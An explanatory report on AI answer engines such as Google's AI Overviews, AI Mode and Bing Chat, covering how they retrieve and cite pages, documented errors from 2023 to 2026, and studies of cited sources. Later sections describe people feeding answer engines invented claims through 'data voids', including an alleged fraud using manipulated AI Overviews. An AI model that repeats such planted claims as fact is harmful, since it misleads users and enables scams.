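# From Ranked Links to Single Answers: What Answer Engines Owe Their Users

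## What changed when search engines began to write answers?

An answer engine, also called generative search, is a search system that writes a single answer to a question from web pages it has just retrieved, usually with citations that link to some of those pages. In late 2026 the main examples are Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT search, Microsoft's Copilot, and Perplexity. Before them, search engines returned ranked results, a list of links ordered by estimated relevance and quality.

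When search engines returned ranked links, they split the work with the reader. The engine retrieved websites from an index and ranked them, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described it in the antitrust case against Google. The reader picked which links to open, noticed who had published each page and when, compared pages that disagreed, and judged which to believe. The order of the list influenced readers, but the alternatives stayed in view. An engine that writes an answer makes a statement about the subject of the search, which a ranked list did not do. It also does the picking and comparing, and much of the judging, before the reader sees anything, which raises the question of what it owes the person who relies on the result.

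Featured snippets were an intermediate step between ranked links and written answers. In January 2014 Google began to place a box above some lists of results, containing a passage quoted from one web page. Google wrote in a later post that these boxes "aren't meant as a sole source of information", and the ordinary listings stayed underneath. Google chose the passage for the user, but the source page was one click away, and opening it could correct for a badly chosen passage. For example, people who searched for how the Romans told the time at night used to get a snippet about sundials, which don't work in the dark, but the page it came from also explained that Romans used water clocks at night.

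Google's post also described a problem that clicking does not fix as easily. Searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets, because the system favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the query. Written answers have the same problem. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". Both of these answers would come from the same system, whereas the contradictory snippets came from two web pages, each with its own author.

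### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks a search engine how often to descale their coffee machine and whether they can use vinegar. The ranked results might include the manufacturer's manual, a shop that sells descaling fluid, a household-tips column and a forum thread. The reader could tell from the list alone which of the four was selling something.

*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of an answer engine. A retriever finds documents for the user's question, a language model writes an answer from them, and an interface shows the answer with its citations. Engineers call the first two steps retrieval-augmented generation.

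The engine often begins by rewriting the question into several searches, a step that Google calls query fan-out. In Google's guide for website owners, the example is a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may search for weedkillers, for ways to clear weeds without chemicals, and for ways to stop them coming back. For the coffee machine, the searches might be "espresso machine descaling schedule", "does vinegar damage coffee machine" and "limescale hard water". The first contains a guess, since the person never said that the machine makes espresso. Someone who types a query into an ordinary search box knows what the engine looked for and can reword it. Here the model chose the wording, and a reader who owns a filter machine has no sign that the search was about espresso machines. In AI Mode, earlier questions in the conversation can also shape the search. According to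 Google's 2025 document, this context sometimes fails to carry over, and sometimes carries over when the user meant to start afresh.

The engine then retrieves pages for each of the searches. Google's guide says that its core ranking systems do this, but evidence from the antitrust case complicates that account. Search Engine Land quotes the court's finding that Google grounds its Gemini models (supplies them with search results to write from) through a technology called FastSearch, which is quicker than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results. Search Engine Land takes FastSearch to be the source for AI Overviews as well. Marie Haynes, a search consultant who went through the trial documents, writes that it is not known whether FastSearch or the regular ranking orders the links in AI Overviews. Her caution seems right, because the quoted finding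 does not mention AI Overviews. Haynes also found in the documents that OpenAI had built its own search index after quality problems with outside providers. Different engines may therefore retrieve different pages for the coffee question. Results can differ even within one company. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, and the links they show will vary. In each case, the reader sees only the pages that the engine chose to show, and cannot scroll down through the other candidates as they could with ranked results.

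The system takes the parts of the retrieved pages that bear on the question. A coffee machine's forty-page manual may contain three sentences about descaling. When the system extracts them, it can leave out the model number they apply to, the year of the manual, or a warning in the next paragraph about aluminium parts. A careful reader of the manual would have had the surrounding text to go by. Google concedes in its 2025 document that AI Overviews and AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context.

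According to Venkit and colleagues, the engine then combines the user's query and the retrieved sources into a prompt, which instructs the model to write a long, self-contained answer based on those sources. If the shop recommends descaling every month, the manual every three months, and a forum member once a year, the answer might read "every one to three months, depending on how hard your water is". This is sensible and possibly better advice than any of the three pages gives alone, but none of them contains it. The engine has made the comparison that the reader used to make. Its answer leaves out the forum member's view and no longer attributes the monthly figure to the shop that profits from it. Scholars disagree about whether a single answer should replace a range of sources.

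Citations are supposed to make up for this. In the design Venkit and colleagues describe, each citation links a statement to the source or sources that support it. Provenance is the traceable path from a claim back to the page and author it came from. A statement is supported, or grounded, if the page cited for it backs it up. In its documentation, Google promises only support, though it is easy to assume that a citation provides both. Google says that its models identify more supporting web pages "while responses are being generated", which allows for a wider and more diverse set of links. A link beside the sentence about vinegar may therefore lead to the page the model drew the sentence from or to a page that happens to agree with it, and the two kinds of link look the same on the screen.

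The two Google products differ most in the last step, display. An AI Overview sits on the ordinary results page, usually above the links, so users can still scroll to the list. In AI Mode, the written answer replaces the list. In both products, the advice on frequency might rest on four pages and the advice on vinegar on one forum post, but the sentences would look equally well supported.

Search engines also decide whether to write an answer at all, and the reader does not see that choice. Elizabeth Reid, who ran Google Search, testified that an AI Overview appears when the company thinks it is "both high quality information and a net add to the page". According to Google's 2025 document, the company also tries to keep overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics, may not show them for breaking news, and limits them where the web holds little good material. When no overview appears,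 the reader cannot tell which of these reasons applied, or whether Google judged that the links were enough.

### What the model holds before it searches

The model's training shapes the answer along with the retrieved pages. A large language model predicts the next token, a short word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, and the training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions reflect the information in that text. The District Court's opinion gives the example of when Abraham Lincoln was born. A trained model can produce the year 1809 without looking anything up.

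By the time the coffee question arrives, the model has already processed many pages about coffee machines in training. It needs this background to recognise that "limescale" and "mineral build-up" are the same problem, and to write a readable paragraph about it. But the background can still affect the answer after the model receives the retrieved pages. Venkit and colleagues note that researchers have had limited success in making a model write only from the documents in its prompt, and that what it learned in training can be noisy or out of date. If most coffee advice on the web used to recommend vinegar, an answer may recommend it too, even when the retrieved manual says not to.

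Google's *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post, says that AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data" because the company ties the model to its web ranking systems. Google's 2025 document on AI Mode describes training that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by its inputs. Both measures should keep answers closer to the retrieved pages, but they don't guarantee that a given sentence came from those pages. The 2025 document also says that AI Mode may in rare cases confidently present something inaccurate.

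The answer can therefore be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it. It might correctly state that vinegar can harm rubber seals, for example, but link to a page that never mentions seals. It might also repeat a mistake from the cited page, which makes it supported but false. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer has to check both whether the cited page supports it and whether it is true, whereas with a quotation from a named page they would only have to check whether it is true.

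### From Bing Chat to AI Mode

The first answer engines reached the public within a few months of each other. Perplexity, a start-up, launched its answer engine in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, which combined a language model with its search engine. Google began testing written answers in May 2023 with people who signed up for the experiment.

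In May 2024 Google made these answers, now called AI Overviews, a default part of search in the United States. This mattered more than the earlier launches because people who had come for links now got a written answer without choosing a service like Perplexity or Bing Chat. Some early answers were absurd and made the news, but Google kept expanding the feature. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it reached more countries in August 2024, over 100 by October, nine European countries in March 2025, and 200 countries and territories by that May. France was the notable exception until 22 July 2026. Users cannot switch the feature off. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that they can select a "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. It also states that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

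OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024. Google's closest counterpart, AI Mode, began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. According to PPC Land, Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States on 20 May 2025 and to more than 40 further countries in October.

For a year the two Google products were fairly separate. People either saw a results page with an overview or chose to enter AI Mode. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company has joined the two worldwide, on desktop and mobile. A question now leads to a results page with an overview, and a follow-up question leads straight into AI Mode, which has no list of results. Google also introduced information agents in the same announcement. These watch the web in the background for changes on a topic and send the user a written update, so the user no longer has to run the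 search. Google planned to release the agents to paying subscribers first, in the summer of 2026.

The products also keep changing. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model for AI Mode in May 2026, and *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* (Southern, 2026) reported another new default in November. Any measurement of an answer engine's performance therefore applies to one version at one date, and that version may be gone by the time the results come out.

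### How many people see written answers

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, told Google's developer conference in May that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. These figures measure reach. A monthly user is normally anyone who encountered the feature at least once in the month, and nobody can turn AI Overviews off, so the larger figure shows how many people Google showed a written answer but is weak evidence of how many wanted one. Google does have some evidence that people like AI Overviews. Reid testified that those who use them search more and are more satisfied with their results, and that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the feature arrived.

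How often a search produces an overview is harder to pin down. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google as if from each of seven countries, which gave them almost 80,000 pages of results. Searches from the United States returned an AI answer 42% of the time, and those from Brazil 33%. The country made little difference compared with the kind of query:

| Kind of query | Share that returned an AI answer |
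|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | 49% |
| Phrased as a statement | 16% |
| Navigational (looking for a particular site) | 4% |
| General knowledge | 56% |
| Health | 51% |
| Shopping | 5% |
| Mentioning Covid | 1% |

Li and Aral drew the queries from nine collections of real searches, one of which consists of questions put to Google. Their 42% is therefore not an estimate for all Google searches, many of which are navigational. The figure is also old, since the seven countries were all those that had AI Overviews when Li and Aral collected the data, before the expansion of October 2024. Airefs, a marketing vendor, reports that commercial trackers' estimates from 2026 range from roughly 20% to 50%. The trackers mostly agree that overviews have spread from factual questions to commercial ones, including shopping, where Li and Aral found very few. The contrast they found between types of query,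 with written answers appearing most often when people are trying to find something out, is probably more durable than the 42% figure.

AI Mode has a billion users, but it accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Its use is growing fast, and Goodwin attributes the growth to AI Overviews, as one would expect after Google built a path from AI Overviews to AI Mode. The average number of prompts in a session has more than doubled since January. People also ask for more at a time. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one.

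These changes don't mean that people are leaving Google for chatbots. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, Southern (2026) reported in September in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*.

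## What went wrong when answer engines were launched, and why?

Answer engines began making public mistakes in February 2023, the same week Google and Microsoft first showed theirs. The mistakes arose at different steps in producing an answer, so no single remedy would have prevented them all. In some cases the web had no good page on the question, a situation Google calls a "data void". In others the engine treated a joke or a forum post as fact, misread a reliable page, or added something that no page contained.

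### Two demonstrations in February 2023

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web". The announcement showed one full answer, to a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to describe to a nine-year-old. Bard gave three, and the last was that Webb took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system" (9to5Google, *Google’s Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*). This was wrong, because the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and Webb was launched in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 8%, which reduced its market value by roughly $100 billion.

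The most likely cause is a misreading. Five months earlier, NASA (2022) had announced that "for the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope" to photograph such a planet directly. This was a first only for that telescope. ESA's *Webb takes its first exoplanet image* (2022) adds that astronomers had discovered the same planet in 2017 using the Very Large Telescope. Bard's answer repeated the "first" without limiting it to the Webb telescope. IFLScience's *Google's Rival To ChatGPT Makes Embarrassing JWST Error* suggested that Bard had confused headlines of this kind. Outsiders can't confirm this, because Google's announcement cited no source for the answer, and the model may have garbled something it learned in training.

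Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing on 7 February and at first escaped criticism. The presenter, Yusuf Mehdi, told the audience that the searches came from a recording made the day before, OnMSFT reported, so the company had had time to check the answers. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, did check them. His post *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), which the AI Incident Database keeps in its public catalogue of AI failures, compares Bing's summary of a quarterly report from Gap, the clothing company, with the report itself:

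| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion | $4.04 billion |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is the unadjusted figure) |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Earnings per share, adjusted | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
| Sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | A fall in the mid-single digits |

Bing gave a real number for gross margin but mislabeled it. The 5.9% and the $0.42 appear nowhere in the report, so the model must have taken them from another source or made them up. These errors are worse for a reader who wants to check the answer, because the report has no passage to compare them with.

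Brereton also examined Bing's advice on vacuum cleaners for pet hair. Bing listed a short cord as a drawback of one handheld model, but the article it cited described a cordless one. Brereton said the details were invented, then added that a corded version with the same name exists. Bing had probably attributed one version's faults to the other. *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reports that CNN found other answers with information that was not in the cited sources.

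Microsoft replied that it had studied Brereton's findings and expected mistakes "during this preview period", ABC 17 News reported. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said that mistakes like Bard's were why his company had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT. *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard* (Prakash, 2023) reports that by July Google's head in the United Kingdom was warning people not to rely on Bard for accurate information. The Microsoft and Google demonstrations are stronger evidence than most embarrassing examples, because the companies had chosen them to make their products look good.

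### Glue, rocks and other jokes

A joke misled Bing the following month. James Vincent of the technology news site The Verge traced the error back through several pages, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Someone on the forum Hacker News had joked that Google had shut Bard down. Bard then gave a user an answer that cited the comment and stated that Bard had closed. The user tweeted the answer, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article as evidence that Bard had been shut down, even though the article was about Bard's mistake.

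Far more people saw the errors that followed the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. One overview recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and another advised people to eat rocks. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reproduced the advice to eat rocks, at one to three a day, and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

Google blamed a data void for the advice to eat rocks. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and few people had written about it seriously, but a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website. Google wrote that the overview "faithfully linked" to that page. The page supported the answer even though it was false, so checking the citation would have found nothing wrong. The engine should not have answered, because its only source was satire.

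Google traced the advice to put glue on pizza to a discussion forum. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the strange answers came from joke comments about ten years old. The data-void explanation fits the glue answer badly, since the web has plenty of sensible advice about pizza. The engine failed to detect that a commenter was joking.

Google said that it had made more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, so that they would not produce an overview, and limited the use of satire. It restricted the use of forum posts and other user-written content where the advice could mislead, and it stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped. For health queries, it added rules about when an overview may appear. All of these changes control which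 questions get an answer and which pages the answer draws on. For misread pages, Google's post mentions only unspecified improvements to its algorithms and the removal of answers that break its policies.

### The health summaries of January 2026

The Guardian tested a range of medical searches and showed Google's AI Overviews to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises the newspaper's findings, published in January 2026. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of the cancer charity the Eve Appeal also called wrong. The mental health charity Mind objected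 to some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders because they could put people off seeking help.

When people searched for the normal range of liver blood tests, Google's AI Overviews listed numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Someone with liver disease could compare their results with the list, conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

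Google disputed the findings. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026) that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that good websites supported it. Many of the individual statements may be accurate, but that does not answer the charities' complaint. A reference range can be correct for one group of patients and still mislead the person who searched for it. People who search for a normal range usually want to interpret their own result, so on the liver tests the charities have the better argument. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) adds that some of the ranges differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, in which case the numbers themselves were wrong.

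Google removed the overviews for the liver searches the Guardian had named. Reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced overviews at first, but TechCrunch found a few hours later that they no longer did. In 2024 Google had written that it does not simply fix queries one by one. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but told the Guardian that AI-written health information could still be inaccurate and confusing. IBTimes UK reported that Google left up overviews on cancer and mental health that experts had criticised.

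### Where each answer went wrong

| Date | Answer | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bard: Webb took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system | Sound page misread (probably) |
| February 2023 | Bing: Gap's adjusted gross margin was 37.4% | Sound page misread |
| February 2023 | Bing: Gap's adjusted operating margin was 5.9% | Model added a figure that was not in the report |
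| March 2023 | Bing: Google had shut Bard down | Joke taken at face value, after several retellings |
| May 2024 | AI Overview: people should eat rocks | Data void, which satire had filled |
| May 2024 | AI Overview: glue keeps cheese on pizza | Forum joke taken at face value |
| January 2026 | AI Overview: normal ranges for liver tests | Context lost from sound pages (probably) |

The table omits the pancreatic cancer advice because the reports do not trace it to a source page. Low-fat diets are common general health advice, so the engine may have applied sound advice from a page to the wrong patients, but that is a guess.

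Google's AI Overviews still misread sources after the 2024 changes. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes tests that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. For a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. For another question, it found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

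Other errors arise when an engine combines pages. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted one another. The reader saw no sign of the disagreement. An engine can also merge true facts about different people or companies into one false description, which *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls entity conflation. Bing's error about a vacuum cleaner's cord was probably an early example. The consequences are more serious when the subject is a person, and two German courts have begun to treat such answers as the platform's own statements.

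### Would a ranked list have done less harm?

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily one page could mislead the engines by publishing an article of invented claims about himself on his own website. Within a day Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claims as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Nobody had seriously written about his subject, so his article filled a data void. The trick does not always work, and a reporter at Business Insider who tried something similar failed. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew of the problem and were working on it.

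Germain argues that the same page would do less harm in a ranked list. A reader who opens a man's personal website and finds him praising himself will suspect bias, but a written answer restates the praise in the engine's words. The argument also applies to the glue. In a forum thread, the reader would have seen that the commenter was anonymous and probably that other people were joking.

This explanation works less well for the rocks example. The satirical article was on the website of a geological software company, and seeing that name in a list might have made a searcher trust it more. Only the article's tone would have shown that it was satire. Bing's source for the closure of Bard was a news article, which also looks respectable in a list. Featured snippets, such as the one about sundials, misled people too. Google replaced the withdrawn liver overviews with short excerpts from ordinary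 results, which can lose their context in the same way.

The ranked list has a clearer advantage when the source is good. A list of links would have sent someone asking about Gap's operating margin to the company's report, which had the right figure. It could not have produced the wrong figure of 5.9%, because a list doesn't state operating margins. The same applies to Yo-Yo Ma and the Hall of Fame. But these arguments rest on how the two systems work, and there is little evidence on outcomes. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers through the traditional results.

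The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women with the help of manipulated AI Overviews that made the man look like a professional American football player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). Fraudsters manipulated ordinary search results long before AI Overviews, but search specialists told Germain that answer engines are now vulnerable to tricks that search engines could already resist.

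Data voids can also fill without any intent to deceive. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. An AI-written page may be accurate, but *Synthetic Sources?* notes a worry among experts that engines will rely on such pages where authoritative ones are missing.

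### Were the errors rare?

Google defended itself in May 2024 by saying that the odd answers came mostly from uncommon searches and that many of the screenshots were fake. The first point is fair for the answer about rocks, since people were trying to provoke silly answers. It does not apply to the answers about liver tests, which are an ordinary thing to look up.

On the second point, Google said that supposed overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared, and told doubters to run the searches themselves. Such a check proves little, because Google was already changing the system and, as the Decoder notes, two identical searches can produce different overviews seconds apart. If an overview fails to reappear, the screenshot may be fake or the answer may have changed, and only Google has the records that would show which. Google's complaint in 2026 that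 many of the Guardian's examples were "incomplete screenshots" is hard to check for the same reason.

Google also reported finding a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure counts answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. It is not an error rate, because a wrong river or a wrong opening year would not normally break those rules. Google also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests, but the post gives no accuracy figures for either.

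The public examples can't supply an error rate either. They are good evidence of how errors arise, since one well-traced case is enough to show that an engine can mistake satire for advice. But people share the answers that are funny or shocking. The answer about eating rocks spread within days because anyone could see the mistake, whereas the operating margin invented for Gap looked like any other percentage, and the press took about a week to notice. Counting viral examples therefore exaggerates how often answers are absurd and misses most of the plausible errors. Estimating the rate takes systematic samples. In one such analysis, reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), one claim in nine lacked support from its source.

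Harm is even harder to count. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance injures someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. A lack of documented injuries from the overviews is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. The Patient Information Forum reports in *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* that 115 British health charities and other organisations signed an open letter about such information in November 2026. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, reports that they are asking the government for safety standards and monitoring of the effects on patients.

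## Which sources does an answer engine use, and what does the reader lose sight of?

When an answer engine merges several pages into one text, the reader has to check the citations for details that a ranked list shows beside each link, such as the website's name and often a date. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined 7,583 AI Overviews collected in March and April 2026 and found that they cited a median of eight pages. Most people would open fewer pages themselves, so a written answer can draw on more evidence than a hurried reader would find. But according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), Google shows only three sources automatically, and the reader has to press a button or a link icon to see the others.

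### What drops out when several pages become one text

An answer often leaves out who published the information. In *AI News Audit*, a study of how AI models use Canadian journalism, Bridgman and Owen (2026) found that 52% of responses linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Google has begun to restore some names. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With Author Names & Source (Again)* (2026) describes overviews that give the author's name in citations to LinkedIn and Medium, where anyone can publish and readers learn little from the site's name.

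An answer can also omit the date of the information it relies on. One overview that Xu and colleagues examined said that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. None of the cited pages gave an end time for that year. One gave 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another said that the show usually lasts about three and a half hours. The estimate is reasonable, but a reader would have taken it for the published schedule.

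A merged text can also hide what kind of page a claim came from. In December 2025 Grossman and colleagues found an overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Of the several sources cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said Paul had won, and the other citations made the answer look better supported than it was.

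Sometimes the missing detail is a financial interest. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product on the strength of a review by a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation, so a check of the citation finds nothing wrong. They count an answer as omitting something material when four conditions hold:

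- the source has a relationship to the subject of the query
- the answer adopts the source's claim
- the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim
- the answer does not disclose it

A manufacturer's page of technical specifications would usually pass, as long as the answer makes its origin clear. Zhou and colleagues tested their definition only on artificial records, so it is unknown how often real answers fail it.

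The cited page may not be the original. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Bridgman and Owen found that when a Canadian story was behind a paywall, the models usually covered it using a free version elsewhere. A reader who follows such a link may find the right facts but will credit the wrong newsroom, and may miss a correction the original publisher made later.

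### Do answer engines cite the pages that ranked search would show?

Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on Google in December 2025. For each query, they recorded the first page of ranked results, the pages cited in any AI Overview, and the pages cited by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with search switched on. The queries included 5,000 representative searches by real users, along with debate questions, product comparisons and searches for local services. They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so 0 means no shared pages and 1 means identical lists.

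AI Overviews and ranked results had an average overlap of 0.18, or roughly three shared pages when each list has about nine. Gemini's overlap was 0.16 with the ranked results and only 0.11 with the AI Overviews, even though all three are Google products. For health queries, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ranked results.

Random variation accounts for only some of this. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the two AI Overviews overlapped by 0.66 and the two ranked lists by 0.78. Trivial edits to the query, such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the overviews more than the ranked lists. On a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list, similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ranked results. A reader who words the question slightly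 differently may therefore not find the same source again.

The overlap looks larger when researchers count websites instead of individual pages. Xu and colleagues found that 70% of the sites an overview cited appeared somewhere on the first page of results, though only 32% were among the top five. A reader would have missed about three in ten of the cited sites even after reading the whole first page.

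Other engines differ more from Google's ranking. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to compare Google with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was tested with and without web search. The 100 sites that AI Overviews cited most had a 68% overlap with the 100 most common in Google's ranked results. For GPT with search, the overlap was 25%. GPT took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10% for either Google system, and almost none from social media and forums. Huang and colleagues call the result an "answer bubble", in which people who ask the same question on different systems get different information and don't know it. The GPT figures come from a small, older model accessed through a programming interface, and may not match what ChatGPT's users see.

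Low overlap does not by itself mean that readers are worse off. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's ranked results with Bing's on 100 queries, and found even less overlap between them than between Google's ranked results and its AI Overviews. People have long received different pages from different search engines. Now a Google user gets two selections of sources on one page, and the less familiar one comes first.

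Two answers can also agree while drawing on different sites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and from Google in Chinese and in English. The cited sites overlapped little in any of the three pairings, and the audit concludes that similarity between answers can't replace a comparison of their sources.

### Are the cited sites more or less credible?

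Studies contradict one another on this. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. They found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ranked results did. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page as a whole. They used an index, based on expert and crowd ratings of news sites, that runs from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.41. The outcome depends on how much of the ranked page they counted:

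| Ranked links counted | Average credibility, sites cited in the overview | Average credibility, ranked links |
|---|---|---|
| Top link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The first pages in this sample held about 32 links each. Few people read that far, so it is fairer to compare the overviews with the top three or five links, and the ranked results are slightly ahead in that comparison. The overviews look much better against the whole page, mainly because they cite less user-posted material from platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. Such material makes up 14% of their citations, compared with 50% of the ranked links. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction.

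The choice of queries and links is the more likely reason that Aral and colleagues reached the opposite result from Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sports, whereas Aral and colleagues sampled from nine collections of real searches. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad credibility classes. That explains little, since the overviews kept their advantage when Xu and colleagues switched to ratings from the same database that Aral and colleagues had used. On questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found almost no difference between AI Overviews and ranked results. The share of rated sources with questionable credibility was 11.4% in AI Overviews, 10.6% in ranked results and 15% in Gemini's answers.

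Studies also conflict over small websites. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked more to the 1,000 most visited sites and less to little-known ones. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, especially at the top of the list, where the first source was one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53% of queries in ranked search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. They also found that both AI systems cited government and educational institutions less often, and that AI Overviews favoured sites that Google owns, such as YouTube. Xu and colleagues' data fit Grossman and colleagues' finding on popular sites better than Aral and colleagues', since the five most common sites supplied 20% of overview citations but 47% of first-page links. None of the three studies shows whether the less famous sites that AI answers cite are specialist sources or merely weaker ones.

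*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that only 9% of some 366,000 citations went to news sources, and that a few outlets received most of those news citations. The engines seldom cited outlets with low credibility. The quality of the cited news sources had no significant effect on user satisfaction, so user ratings give developers little reason to make the engines choose better ones.

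Some outlets are missing from answers because they have refused access. *Revealed*, an undated analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries. Grossman and colleagues list 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the New York Times, and all of them block the crawler setting that governs Gemini's use of their pages. A person who reads an answer without the BBC in it can't tell whether the BBC had nothing on the subject, had worse coverage, or had blocked the engine.

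### Pages that AI wrote

A citation can lead to a page that has no human author. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 16% of the sources cited across the four engines were AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. They took 432 of their 712 questions from real conversations with AI search tools and entered them through each engine's ordinary interface, so the results should resemble what users see. The figure depends on Pangram, a detection tool that can make mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the engines favour AI-written pages, because a ranked list might contain just as many.

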